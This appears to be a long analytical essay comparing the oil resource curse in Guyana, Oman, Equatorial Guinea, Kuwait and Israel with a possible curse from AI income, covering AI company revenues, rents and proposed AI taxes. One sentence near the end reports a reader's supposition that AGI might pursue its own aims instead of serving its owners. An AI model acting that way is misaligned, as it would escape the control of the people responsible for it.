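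ExxonMobil announced in May 2015 that it had found oil off the coast of Guyana, a country of about 800,000 people, and production began in December 2019. GDP per head has since tripled. Oil now supplies over 37% of government revenue and 92% of exports by value, and the national budget more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2025. Guyana was a democracy before the oil, though not one that people considered secure.

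Guyana's democratic crisis came after the oil discovery but mostly before the revenue. In December 2018 President David Granger's government lost a confidence motion by one vote. The constitution required an election within 90 days, but the government delayed it for over a year. Granger's side narrowly lost the March 2020 election, and people aligned with his administration tried to alter the count in the most populous district. He left office only in August, after a ruling by the Caribbean Court of Justice and pressure from Caribbean neighbours, Britain, Canada and the United States. Guyana's V-Dem score for electoral democracy has fallen since 2018 to levels last seen around 2000.

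Swenson and Schmoll trace the crisis to older causes. Most Indo-Guyanese vote for one large party and most Afro-Guyanese for the other. Parties win seats in parliament in proportion to their votes, but the list with the most votes takes the presidency, and the winner faces few checks. A party with the smaller ethnic base can expect to lose most elections and gets little when it loses. Granger's party had rigged elections during the autocracy that began in 1968, and it had refused to accept defeat in 1997 and 2001, before Guyana found oil.

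The study also draws on 11 interviews with politicians, officials, diplomats, journalists and other experts. Most thought that oil might have given Granger an extra reason to try to stay in power, but that the main causes were distrust between the parties and weak commitment to democracy. A former auditor general said that "oil or no oil, the problem would have been the same".

### How much Guyana can rule out

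Good evidence shows that Guyana's troubles are older than its oil, but it is harder to show that oil did not make them worse. Everyone competing for office in 2020 knew that the winner would be the first to spend large oil revenues, and theories in which oil makes power more valuable predict a harder fight in those circumstances.

A crisis in 2014, before the discovery, gives a rough comparison. President Donald Ramotar of the rival party suspended parliament to escape a confidence vote he expected to lose. Under pressure he allowed an election the following May, lost it narrowly and gave up power. Granger, in much the same position after the discovery, resisted for far longer. Oil may have given him more to lose, or his party may have been more willing to cheat than Ramotar's. Two episodes involving different parties are not enough to tell which.

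Swenson and Schmoll argue that oil cannot be driving the decline because neither repression nor patronage has grown as the theory predicts. Freedom House still considers that Guyana respects civil liberties. But two of their figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Public employment rose only from 22% to 23% of the workforce between late 2017 and early 2021, but that period ended little more than a year after oil production began and before most of the growth in the budget. Police spending has grown more slowly than the budget as a whole, but when a budget quadruples, police spending could triple and still grow more slowly.

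Recent events in Guyana look more like the spending channel. In 2021 a new government loosened the rules of the country's two-year-old oil fund, and in 2024 it sharply raised the amount it could withdraw. That same year it announced free university tuition, lower electricity bills, a higher minimum wage and a one-off cash grant of 1,000 dollars. It won the September 2025 election with a larger majority. European Union observers called the election competitive and peaceful but complained of an "undue advantage of incumbency". This resembles Ross's argument that oil helps elected leaders stay in office, although lowering people's bills may also simply have made the government popular.

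Swenson and Schmoll think such spending may even protect democracy. In Timor-Leste, another young oil state, democracy grew stronger while governments withdrew far more from their oil fund than its rules recommended. In Guyana, anger at the generous terms of the ExxonMobil contract helped a new party come second in the 2025 election, led by a businessman whom the United States had sanctioned over bribery and tax evasion. He might have done even better if little of the money had reached voters. His success also fits the experiments in Ghana and Uganda, since Guyanese voters were angry about losing oil money that had never come out of their wages.

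The choice of Guyana as a most-likely case is open to question. As Swenson and Schmoll acknowledge, it has three features that other scholars expect to protect a country: the oil lies offshore, private companies operate the fields, and the country was a democracy when it found the oil. By one estimate, the companies received about 85.5% of the project's revenue up to 2021 and the government 14.5%. If oil is dangerous mainly when the rent reaches the ruler, Guyana had faced little of that danger by then. A finding of no harm could mean that the theory is wrong or that these protections worked.

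Guyana also cannot be used to test whether oil keeps autocrats in power, because it has not had an autocrat since it found oil. Schmoll and Swenson accept, in the abstract of *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, that there is substantial evidence that it does. They disagree with the theory about fragile democracies, and Guyana is evidence against the idea that oil quickly and automatically breaks such democracies down. It will be a better test once its government has relied on large oil revenues for a decade or two.

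### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Eibl and Hertog open their study by comparing how people live in Oman and Equatorial Guinea, where rulers have oil money and no voters to answer to.

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Resource rent per head, 1995–2014 | Slightly above $8,000 | Slightly above $8,000 |
| Ruler | Sultan Qaboos, 1970–2020 | Teodoro Obiang, since 1979 |
| Measure of early death | Child mortality | Infant mortality |
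| Deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Regional average, 2010 | 32 | 89 |

Mortality fell by 94% in Oman and 59% in Equatorial Guinea. One figure is labelled infant mortality, which counts deaths in the first year, and the other child mortality, which usually counts deaths before the age of five. If the labels are right, the table understates the gap, because infant deaths are only some of all child deaths.

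Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar oil rents only in the later years. Oman began to export oil in 1967, while Equatorial Guinea became a large producer only in the mid-1990s. Much of Oman's progress therefore came before Equatorial Guinea had oil money to spend. But even after more than a decade of high rents, Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality was above the average for sub-Saharan Africa, where many countries have no oil.

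Oman shows that oil money does not automatically produce welfare. Sultan Said, Qaboos's father, had oil revenue for three years and spent very little of it on his people. He allocated 75% of his 1968 budget to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He thought schools were dangerous and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people".

A revolt had begun in 1965 in Dhofar, Oman's southern region. In 1968 its leaders became openly Marxist and said they wanted to liberate the whole country. Many of their fighters cared less about Marxism than about hunger, and they could see living standards rising in neighbouring oil states while their own sultan saved his money. A second movement began organising in the rest of Oman in 1969. When it attacked the armed forces there in 1970, Qaboos and his British backers deposed his father, the sultan.

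The new sultan announced schools, clinics and water supplies within days. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year. Between 1970 and 1973, the number of schools grew from 3 to 68 and the number of clinics from 13 to 29. Government spending more than doubled by 1971 and rose by another 70% in 1972. The sultan paid for this without having to cut spending on the war. In 1975 his government spent over 500 million rials, compared with about 20 million before the coup, and 45% of it went to defence and security.

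British records support the claim that fear of revolution drove the change. Qaboos and the British both believed that development would help prevent a revolution, and diplomats soon reported that better government was drawing Dhofaris away from the rebels. The services continued after the army defeated the rebels, which it had done by 1976. At least while the money lasts, this counts somewhat against Drago and Laine's worry that a ruler will withdraw what he once conceded.

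But the ruler changed along with the policy. Qaboos had complained in private years earlier that his father, Said, ignored people's demands, so he might have built schools without a revolt. Said faced the same rebels for five years and did not change course. The threat mattered because it persuaded others to remove him. Eibl and Hertog concede that British influence and rivalry within the ruling family make Oman unusual, but they present evidence that other Gulf monarchies also expanded welfare when they felt threatened, including some with no palace coup or colonial power.

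Equatorial Guinea fits Eibl and Hertog's theory less firmly. They describe a state that hardly exists outside the security services and a president whose small circle keeps the oil money, but they do not examine his decisions as they do those of the Omani sultans. The country's history and neighbours also differ from Oman's in many ways. Eibl and Hertog have to rely on their wider statistical comparison to show that revolt explains the difference in welfare.

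### Autocracy without poverty

Equatorial Guinea does have the kind of mass poverty that Irwin and colleagues attribute to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. The National's *Myths and truths of the resource curse* reported that more than 70% of the country's people were poor, although average income was above 30,000 dollars, close to South Korea's. Such extreme neglect seems unusual among the states with the most rent per head.

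The claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia as well as Oman. Eibl and Hertog describe the Gulf oil monarchies as quite successful at providing basic public services. Venezuela does have mass poverty, but that poverty became much worse after oil income collapsed in the 2010s, so the country is a weak example of a government with more rent than it needs.

Correcting the error changes the warning about AI more than it weakens it. Irwin and colleagues fear that a government funded by taxes on AI would let its citizens become poor. The case of Oman suggests that such a government might instead pay for good schools and hospitals while its citizens remain unable to vote it out. Measures of poverty or health would not reveal that loss of political power.

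### Citizens whose work the economy hardly needs

The smaller Gulf monarchies are the closest oil parallel to the labour claim. Their governments get most of their revenue from oil and gas, and migrants do most of the work in the private sector. According to Swenson and Schmoll, 80% to 90% of employed Kuwaiti and Emirati citizens work for the state. Many of these jobs are a way to distribute oil money, and private production would continue if the people holding them stayed at home.

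These citizens kept salaries, subsidies and free services when the private economy stopped depending on them, so they did not become destitute. But a government job is an insecure entitlement. A worker with skills that many employers want can risk annoying one of them, while someone whose income comes from the ruler's oil money has nowhere else to earn the same.

The migrants, by contrast, are essential to the private economy, yet they cannot vote, and the authorities can deport those who cause trouble. Their usefulness gives them little political power because employers can recruit replacements from abroad. This qualifies the labour claim, since workers can bargain only if they are hard to replace as well as useful. It also means citizens can lose bargaining power when low-paid foreign workers arrive, long before machines can do the citizens' jobs.

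### Kuwait's parliament

Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates had similar economies, but their citizens had different political rights. Herb (2015), in *The Wages of Oil*, contrasts Kuwait, which had the most influential parliament of any oil-rich Gulf monarchy, with Dubai, whose rulers hoped to build a global business centre with millions of immigrants. Dubai is part of the United Arab Emirates, where a limited electorate chooses half of the national council and the other half is appointed, according to The Soufan Center. Both states had large oil revenues and employed most of their citizens, so neither fact can explain why only Kuwait had a parliament that could obstruct its rulers.

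The two paths may still be connected. People with secure government jobs gain little from new businesses that mostly hire foreigners, so an elected parliament has reason to prefer higher public salaries to a boom like Dubai's. Consistent with this, Kuwait developed few industries besides oil. A ruler without such a parliament can pursue growth even if his citizens didn't ask for it and don't work in the new businesses.

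Kuwait's parliament first sat in 1963 and lasted, with interruptions, for six decades of oil wealth. Emirs suspended it in 1976 and 1986. According to Arab Center Washington DC's *The Supremacy of Executive Power in Kuwait*, the ruling family met prominent Kuwaitis in October 1990, while in exile after Iraq's invasion, and the United States pressed the emir to restore the assembly once the war was over. Kuwaitis elected a new one in 1992. Despite his oil money, the emir still needed his citizens and his allies when he had lost control of the country.

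Kuwait's current emir, Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, dissolved the assembly on 10 May 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution. International IDEA's *Kuwait's Emir dissolves parliament and suspends part of the Constitution* (2024) reports that the suspension could last up to four years and that legislative power passed to the emir and his government. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out that he also suspended the article that forbade such a suspension. Kuwait had held ten elections in 18 years amid repeated deadlock between parliament and government. That deadlock explains the timing better than oil does, since the country had been rich all along. The emir and his family had always controlled the government, and the assembly was one of the few limits on their power, so its dissolution was not a democratic breakdown in the sense used by the statistical studies.

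Kuwait still had no parliament in September 2026. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026) reports that final court rulings on 5 September sentenced five former members of its last parliaments and a user of the social network X to prison terms of one to three years. The charges included spreading false news, insulting judges and challenging the emir's powers. Some of the cases arose from posts criticising a requirement for residents to register their fingerprints and faces.

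The government has also revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people. El Balad's *الكويت تلغي حق المتجنّسين في الانتخاب والترشح والتعيين بالهيئات النيابية* reports that they include every woman who had gained it through marriage since 1987. Deutschlandfunk's *Kuwait entzieht eingebürgerten Bewohnern Wahlrecht* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the emir took the vote from naturalised Kuwaitis, who had previously gained it after 30 years.

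Kuwait's official reasons for stripping people of citizenship include dual nationality and forged documents. But a rentier government can also exclude people without losing revenue, and the citizens who remain may profit. If 100 citizens pay no tax and share 1,000 of oil money, each receives 10. If the ruler strips five of citizenship, the others can receive about 10.5 each. If the same 100 people had each paid the state 10 more than they received, losing five of them would have cost it 50. There is no evidence that this calculation motivated the Kuwaiti policy.

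### Why the Gulf is an imperfect match

Gulf rulers have done without their citizens' labour in only part of the economy. Citizens still run the ministries and courts and serve in the police and army. Some of them may do little, but a ruler who lost the loyalty of all of them could not govern. The labour claim concerns a ruler who does not need citizens for this work either. Gulf states also have few citizens relative to their oil income, so keeping them comfortable costs a ruler less than it would in a large country.

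Foreign soldiers come closer to what the comparison is missing. Eibl and Hertog cite the political scientist Sean Yom's argument that a regime with foreign support can choose repression because it no longer has to win supporters at home. Their tentative tests found that revolts led to more welfare even where regimes did not rely on such support, which leaves open how much less generous a well-protected ruler would be. In Oman, Iran's military help arrived in late 1972, after Qaboos had made the main decisions about welfare.

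Foreign protectors also have their own aims. The British officials who kept Sultan Said's regime going had urged him for years to build schools and hospitals, and when his refusal put the country at risk, they helped his son overthrow him.

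## What is known so far about AI income and government budgets

Unlike the Gulf monarchies' oil money, AI income goes first to private companies, and governments get a share of it mainly through ordinary taxes. To compare the two, researchers need to measure AI income as they measure oil income: how much there is, how much of it is rent, who receives it and what share of a government's budget it provides.

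### What the leading companies earn

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, and was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. US rules require the full-year accounts in such a filing to be audited, but half-year figures are usually unaudited.

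OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, has not published its accounts, but the journalist Ed Zitron reported its audited figures for 2025, and the Financial Times verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.1 billion and its costs at $34 billion.

Later figures for OpenAI are less reliable. AI companies often quote "annualised revenue", which usually means one month's sales multiplied by twelve. News reports in September 2026 put OpenAI's at about $70 billion, but the Financial Times then reported, from documents that OpenAI's investors had received, that it was close to $50 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* attributes the higher figure to investors, who had started from $40 billion in August and added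 the 70% growth that OpenAI told them about. An unnamed source instead told CNBC that the higher figure counted the gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships to make comparison with Anthropic easier.

OpenAI's $50 billion is not directly comparable with the $65 billion that Business Today gives for Anthropic at the end of July, because the two companies calculate annualised revenue differently. OpenAI's figure had hardly changed by the end of November, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times carried as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*.

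The largest profits are in chips. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports the results of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, for the three months to 25 October 2026. Nvidia's profit in those three months was four times Anthropic's revenue over six months.

| Company and period | Revenue | Profit or loss | Basis of the figures |
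|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Operating loss of $8.1 billion | Audited, in a public filing |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Operating loss of $0.7 billion | In a public filing, usually unaudited |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | Operating loss of $20.9 billion | Audited, but not published by the company |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $50 billion, annualised | Not known | Unnamed sources |
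| Nvidia, three months to October 2026 | $115.8 billion | Net profit of $65.3 billion | Published by the company, usually unaudited |

Google and Meta also develop leading models, but they earn most of their money from advertising, so outsiders cannot easily separate their AI profits from the rest.

### Why revenue is not rent

Adding up the companies' revenues would count the same money more than once. Suppose customers pay a developer $100. The developer pays $55 of that to a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company spends $30 of the $55 on chips. The developer, cloud company and chip maker report total revenue of $185, although customers paid only $100. The $55 is realistic because Anthropic spent $8.9 billion of its $16.3 billion on computing and infrastructure.

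Anthropic's reported loss also poorly reflects how its business is doing. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives a net loss of $80.7 billion in six months, but $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge with no cash payment. The charge arose because Anthropic had issued notes that investors could convert into shares, and the value of what it owed them rose with the company's valuation. Its operating loss was only 4% of revenue, compared with 184% a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the company profitable and notes that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion.

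Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion. A competitive return of 10% a year on that sum would be about $7 billion every six months, while the company's adjusted net income, which leaves out some costs, was $2.7 billion. The comparison is rough because some of the money arrived recently and most of it is still in the bank, but it suggests that Anthropic was not yet earning rent.

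Investors are paying for rent they expect later, and they disagree about how much there will be. Before the share sale, Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, while the research firm New Constructs valued it at $150 billion.

Developers have also promised much of their future revenue to suppliers. OpenAI has agreed to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, which equals 15 years of revenue at its November rate. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion.

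Competition could eliminate the developers' rent. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig 2026) describes how leading Chinese laboratories release their strongest models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. If these models are good enough for most purposes, no developer can charge much more than the cost of computing. Wossnig cites an estimate by the commentator Dave Friedman that the price of a given amount of AI-generated text has fallen roughly two-hundredfold a year.

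### Where the rent settles

At present, Nvidia earns the clearest rent. Its gross margin was 74.8%, so each dollar of sales cost it about 25 cents to supply. After research, other expenses and tax, it kept 56 cents of each dollar as profit. If competition would have left it 15 cents, a generous margin for most manufacturers, the other 41 cents were rent.

This rent may not last, because much of the money comes from companies building data centres in the hope of future sales. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that investors are increasingly uneasy about how much of this building depends on debt. If investors stopped lending, Nvidia could lose sales even if people used AI as much as before.

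Some of the rent may be moving to memory chip makers. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, and it attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts. Buyers sign such contracts when they expect a shortage, but the contracts do not show how much profit the memory makers earn.

Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, uses a theoretical model to work out when computing would keep earning rent. In one version, computers are one input to production and people want a fixed amount of the product. As AI improves, each computer does more, so the same number can meet that demand with less of the other inputs. Computing becomes abundant and its rent falls almost to zero. In the other version, the number of computers strictly limits output and people want more than they can get, so buyers bid against each other and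 the rent persists. The number of computers can be the same in both versions, so owning a scarce machine guarantees rent only while demand exceeds what the machines can do.

AI cannot easily multiply land, sites and energy connections. The model also implies that cheap AI raises their rents only if total spending on what AI produces falls. Suppose people spend $40 on software and AI cuts its price to a tenth. If they use five times as much, they spend $20, and some of the money they save goes into bidding up the price of land. If they use fifteen times as much, they spend $60 and have less left for land.

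Song's results come from equations and invented numbers, not market data. According to the draft's statement on AI use, AI tools helped extensively with the derivations, and a person must still check all the proofs before submission. The basic model also assumes competition, so its results do not rule out lasting rents for a developer with market power.

### AI income beside today's tax revenue

Rich democracies still depend mainly on taxing what people earn and buy. In the average member of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, personal income tax and social security contributions each provide roughly a quarter of tax revenue. Taxes on goods and services provide nearly a third.

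The Intelligence Curse puts corporate taxes at 11.5% of the average OECD state's revenue in 2022, compared with about 30% from oil in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching these shares for signs that the curse is beginning. The OECD figure includes taxes on every kind of company, so the share from AI must be much smaller.

A government could reach an oil state's share in two very different ways. The table starts with an OECD state that collects 100 in total.

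| Situation (illustrative) | Corporate taxes | All other revenue | Total | Corporate share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average OECD state, 2022 | 11.5 | 88.5 | 100 | 11.5% |
| Corporate taxes more than triple | 37.9 | 88.5 | 126 | 30% |
| Other revenue falls by 70% | 11.5 | 26.8 | 38 | 30% |
| Corporate taxes grow to 23 times as much | 265.5 | 88.5 | 354 | 75% |

So either a rich government or one that had lost most of its income could have the 30% share. Anyone who uses Drago and Laine's indicator also needs to watch total revenue.

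Even Nvidia's profits are small compared with the US budget. If Nvidia paid the 21% federal rate on all its profits, it would owe about $70 billion a year at its latest pace, a little over 1% of the more than $5 trillion the federal government collects. Deductions and foreign taxes probably make the real share smaller. Anthropic and OpenAI have been making operating losses, so they are unlikely to owe much tax on profits. This estimate leaves out the taxes their employees and shareholders pay on salaries and gains from shares.

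AI income could affect budgets sooner in Taiwan, whose largest company, TSMC, makes Nvidia's main chips, and in South Korea, where Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the world's memory. But tax revenue from these companies can disappear quickly. When memory prices collapsed in 2023, Samsung's core company made an operating loss and owed no South Korean corporate tax for that year.

### How governments could claim more of it

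Some governments have begun to claim AI income through means other than ordinary taxes. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel. Nvidia and AMD also agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. Neither arrangement gives it a large claim on AI rents, because Intel has sold few AI chips and the revenue agreement covers only a small part of Nvidia's and AMD's business. State funds in Abu Dhabi and Qatar own minority stakes in AI developers, bought largely with oil and gas money.

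A public fund like the one Bernie Sanders proposes would own far more, but it might not have much to spend. Suppose a US fund held half of OpenAI at its latest valuation of $1.25 trillion and spent 3% of its value a year, as Norway's rule allows. That would be about $19 billion a year, less than 0.5% of federal revenue. Because OpenAI makes losses, the fund would have to sell shares or borrow to raise that money.

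Other proposals would tax the use of AI, often by the token, the unit of text for which developers usually charge. Wossnig lists several American proposals from 2026. The businessman Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge on each token. Gabriel Weinberg, who runs the search engine DuckDuckGo, suggested a 10% surcharge on token bills to help workers who lose their jobs. The Senate candidate Mallory McMorrow included a token tax in her plan to fund retraining. Dario Amodei has raised the idea of a 3% levy on revenue from the use of models.

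At current sales, such taxes would raise little. The annualised revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic add up to about $115 billion, though the two figures are calculated differently. A 3% levy on that total would raise $3.5 billion, and a 10% surcharge would raise $11.5 billion, which is about 0.2% of federal revenue.

Friedman objects that a token is not a stable thing to tax. Developers decide how their models divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the token count without changing the service. A fixed charge would also soon be out of proportion to the price. A $1 tax on a million tokens that cost $10 would be twenty times the price if the price fell two-hundredfold, to 5 cents.

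Irwin and colleagues avoid much of this problem by making the tax a percentage of the bill. Cloud companies would check how many tokens developers had processed. If they could not verify the number, they would apply a standard rate based on average use, and if that failed, they would inspect the system. Only final consumers would pay, so a chatbot that one business sold to another would be exempt. This exemption protects investment but leaves many of the developers' sales untaxed.

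Another objection is that a tax on American developers would push customers towards foreign ones. Irwin and colleagues would tax AI where people use it, so foreign and domestic developers would pay alike. Countries without their own AI companies would also get some of the revenue. But developers could pass the tax on in higher prices, and the government would then be taxing its citizens' purchases more than the developers' rent. The International Monetary Fund and the Brookings Institution, a think tank, prefer broader taxes to one that singles out AI.

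### A simulated British budget after automation

Wossnig simulated a country that automates most of its work but buys its AI from abroad. He used Britain as the example, but the model is general and he did not fit it closely to British data. The model includes 2,000 households, as well as companies, a government and foreign owners. In the simulation, machines eventually do about 95% of routine tasks and 99% of office and professional tasks.

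The foreign AI company charges a licence fee equal to a quarter of the value that office and professional work produces. The fee sends about 13% of national output abroad every year. Ordinary corporate tax collects almost nothing, because companies deduct the fee from their profits and competition removes most of the profit that remains.

| Policy in the simulation | Tax collected from automation, % of output | Foreign owners' share of the country's capital |
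|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0.0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI income earned in the country | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on the licence fee, shared out among residents | 4.0 | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2 | 48% |

The robot tax raises less because anyone can build robots, so competition keeps the profits from them low, while the rent goes to whoever owns the AI model. If the rent goes untaxed, the foreign company uses its income to buy up the country's capital.

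The ownership result depends on the assumption that foreign owners can spend the money only inside the country. When Wossnig let them take all of it home as goods, they ended up owning none of the capital, but output fell to about 70% of its previous level. Tax revenue also depends on how the company reacts. When the company could easily record its income in a low-tax country, revenue from a fuller set of taxes fell from 7.6% to 5.3% of output.

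When Wossnig instead assumed that the AI company was domestic, as in the United States, the rent stayed in the country but went mainly to households that already owned shares. A wealth tax could then reach it, unlike in the British case, where the owners lived abroad.

Wossnig assumed the size of the rent instead of estimating it. He used an illustrative figure of a quarter of the value from professional work, based on how far above their costs dominant companies in other industries set their prices. The rent rose to about a quarter of output if the AI company could raise its prices as the economy came to depend on it, and approached half if AI companies also took over a growing share of production. If competition from open-weight models removed the developer's advantage, the rent fell to zero, which solved the problem of foreign ownership but left the government no rent to tax.

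British government revenue is now about 40% of GDP. AI taxes worth 5.2% of output would provide about 13% of a budget that size, slightly more than all corporate taxes provide in the average OECD state. If the government captured the entire AI rent, worth 13% of output, AI would provide about a third of the budget, similar to oil's share in Norway. If the rent reached half of output, it could pay for the whole budget with money left over.

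No company's accounts from 2026 can show which of these is most likely. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold in a year, but Mowshowitz reports that growth slowed in the third quarter, and OpenAI's sales have stalled since September. Customers can still hire people instead of paying for AI, which limits what developers can charge. After full automation, only competition from rival AI systems would limit prices, and today's prices are weak evidence of how strong that competition would be.

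## How far the oil findings carry over to AI

No country has ever run its economy, civil service and army almost without people, so forecasts about the politics of AI income have to rely on evidence from other settings. A finding from one setting applies to another only if the same mechanism operates in both. Forecasters also need to know what made the effect larger or smaller in the original setting, and how the new setting compares on those points.

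Suppose a trial finds that a sleeping pill adds 20 minutes of sleep for young patients and 60 for old ones. If half the patients were young, the average gain was 40 minutes. In a town where nine in ten people are young, the average gain should be 24 minutes, provided the pill works the same way there. If no children took part, the trial provides no estimate for children.

The mechanism in the oil studies is that money reaches a ruler, who can then tax less and spend more on supporters and soldiers. The effect seems to have been stronger after governments began taking most of the profits, and in countries where few institutions limited the ruler. To apply these findings to AI, a forecaster has to know who would collect the AI income and what could restrain them. Every country in the studies needed its people's work, so the studies provide no direct evidence about what would happen if AI made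 that work unnecessary.

### Who would collect the rents

By 1974 governments were taking about 98% of oil profits, whereas AI profits go first to companies and their shareholders. Mandiner's *Gazdagság munka nélkül* (2026), a Hungarian opinion article, points out that most households share in AI investment only through pension and investment funds, if at all. As long as companies keep the rents, the revenue claim hardly applies, because it concerns rents that fund the ruler.

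Private owners of a resource can harm a democracy in other ways. *Can Fossil-Fuel Wealth Weaken Even Strong Democracies?* (Paz-Sawicki, 2026) summarises a study by Ariel Paz-Sawicki and Lior Herman of Israel after companies found large offshore gas fields in 2009 and 2010. When the finance minister proposed a windfall tax, the industry ran a pressure campaign against him, and the Obama administration intervened on behalf of the American company that operated the fields. Parliament still raised the taxes in 2011, which doubled the public's share of the profits. But when the competition commissioner tried to break up the gas monopoly in 2015, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu overrode him, and the monopoly kept 90% of the gas.

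Paz-Sawicki and Herman used 22 interviews and public records to identify 32 former officials who had gone to work for the gas industry, including three competition commissioners. Gas owners also held stakes in, or had business ties with, the two leading television channels and several newspaper groups. The V-Dem Institute stopped classing Israel as a liberal democracy in 2023 and moved it down to its next category, electoral democracy. Paz-Sawicki offers the link between gas and this decline as a hypothesis. The study has no comparison country, and Israel's democracy was under strain from several other sources, including the occupation of the Palestinian population and rising ultra-nationalism.

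In rentier state theory, the danger is that the government has the money and can ignore everyone else. The Israeli case shows a different danger, in which owners with money put pressure on officials. AI companies may be able to do the same on a larger scale. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that they could set technical and safety standards that pre-empt or constrain government regulation. But the gas companies in Israel lost the dispute over tax, which suggests that an elected government can capture rents from a determined industry.

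Governments might therefore tax AI companies heavily or nationalise them, as oil states did in the 1970s. That would make the comparison with oil much closer, but these governments would also face problems that oil governments did not.

Neither an oil well nor a data centre can be moved to another country, but an AI developer can move its computing to a data centre elsewhere. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a tax on data centres encourages developers to train and run their models where taxes are lower, unless governments coordinate. Taxes on consumption are harder to avoid this way. The paper also suggests taxing economic rents where access to computing, energy, data and talent is so limited that smaller rivals cannot compete.

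A government that seized an AI company would get its offices, machines and current models. An oil field can keep producing for years with little new investment, but customers may abandon a model within months if a rival releases a better one. The government would have to retain the engineers and keep paying for new models, or stop its citizens from using competitors' products.

Bernie Sanders's plan would give the US government a half stake in the major AI companies, which *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) values at about $7 trillion. Cameron objects that technology companies are very different from the industries that pay for funds such as Norway's. If the government spent 3% of the portfolio a year, as Norway's rule allows, it would have $210 billion, or about 4% of what it now collects. That would be a useful addition to the budget, but the government would still need taxpayers.

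Most other governments have no leading AI company to seize. They could tax the use of AI with a token tax, which Irwin and colleagues want in place before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. But if that tax became a government's main source of income, it would create the kind of dependence that Irwin and colleagues fear.

### Whether the rents would last

The AI version of the curse looks more durable because AI, unlike oil, does not run out. In the countries that Andersen, Hamang and Ross studied, democracy scores rose after oil production began to decline. If income from AI never declined, citizens would have no similar chance for more democracy.

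The Gulf monarchies may be the first to test whether the oil findings carry over to AI. Soliman (2026) writes in *AI, the Gulf, and the US* that they see their income and influence from oil beginning to shrink, and treat AI as a hedge and perhaps a new foundation for their power. If the hedge works, AI income would arrive just as falling oil income might have forced their rulers to make concessions.

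AI rents can disappear even if the technology stays. Oil yields rent in a competitive market because some fields are cheaper to work than others. If buyers need oil from fields where a barrel costs 60 dollars to produce, the price must be at least 60 dollars, and the owner of a field where it costs 20 earns at least 40 dollars a barrel in rent. AI developers use similar chips and similar amounts of electricity, so their costs probably differ less. Their rent depends more on having a model that rivals cannot match.

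Axios' *The 2010s oil bust could tell us AI's future* (2025) reports a comparison between AI computing and the American shale oil industry, which low-cost Saudi supply undercut a decade ago. Cheap Chinese computing could undercut American data centres in the same way. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, treats who gains from automation as a hard economic question that depends on conditions in several markets.

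Some readers of Drago and Laine's essays object that competition makes it impossible to live on AI rents, because AI companies have to put everything they earn into staying ahead. The owner of an oil field, they argue, knows roughly what it is worth and can sit back and collect the money, whereas an AI company that stopped spending on new models would soon lose its customers to a rival that hadn't.

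A reader raised a related objection, that AGI might pursue its own aims instead of serving its owners as a resource would. Drago replied that he was claiming only that AGI creates similar incentives, not that it would behave like a resource. This also answers part of the objection about competition, because companies that spend all their profits on competing still have no reason to hire people whom machines can replace. But if they have no rent left, governments have none to tax, and the revenue claim fails.

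Competition lowers the price of AI, which leaves less rent to fund a government but makes it cheaper to replace workers. A government might then have neither oil-style income nor a productive population to tax.

*Compute Curse*, an online essay, considers another objection, that countries find oil but have to build computing power. The essay attributes much of the harm in oil states to nobody having earned the money, so political factions fight over it and effort no longer brings a reward. Computing power, by contrast, comes from deliberate research and engineering. The essay replies that the long growth of computing power still looks more like a strong default than the objection implies.

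The number of people the AI industry needs matters more to the treasury than how hard its engineers worked. If a few thousand specialists produce most of the taxable income, the government has a reason to look after them and the universities that train them, but no similar reason to pay for everyone else's schooling.

### Customers and suppliers in other countries

An oil exporter can neglect its own people without losing sales, because its customers live elsewhere. AI companies in the United States make much of their revenue at home. If the people who buy from their business customers lose their wages, sales of everything AI helps produce could fall. This gives AI companies and the governments that tax them some interest in keeping people's incomes up, which oil rulers lack.

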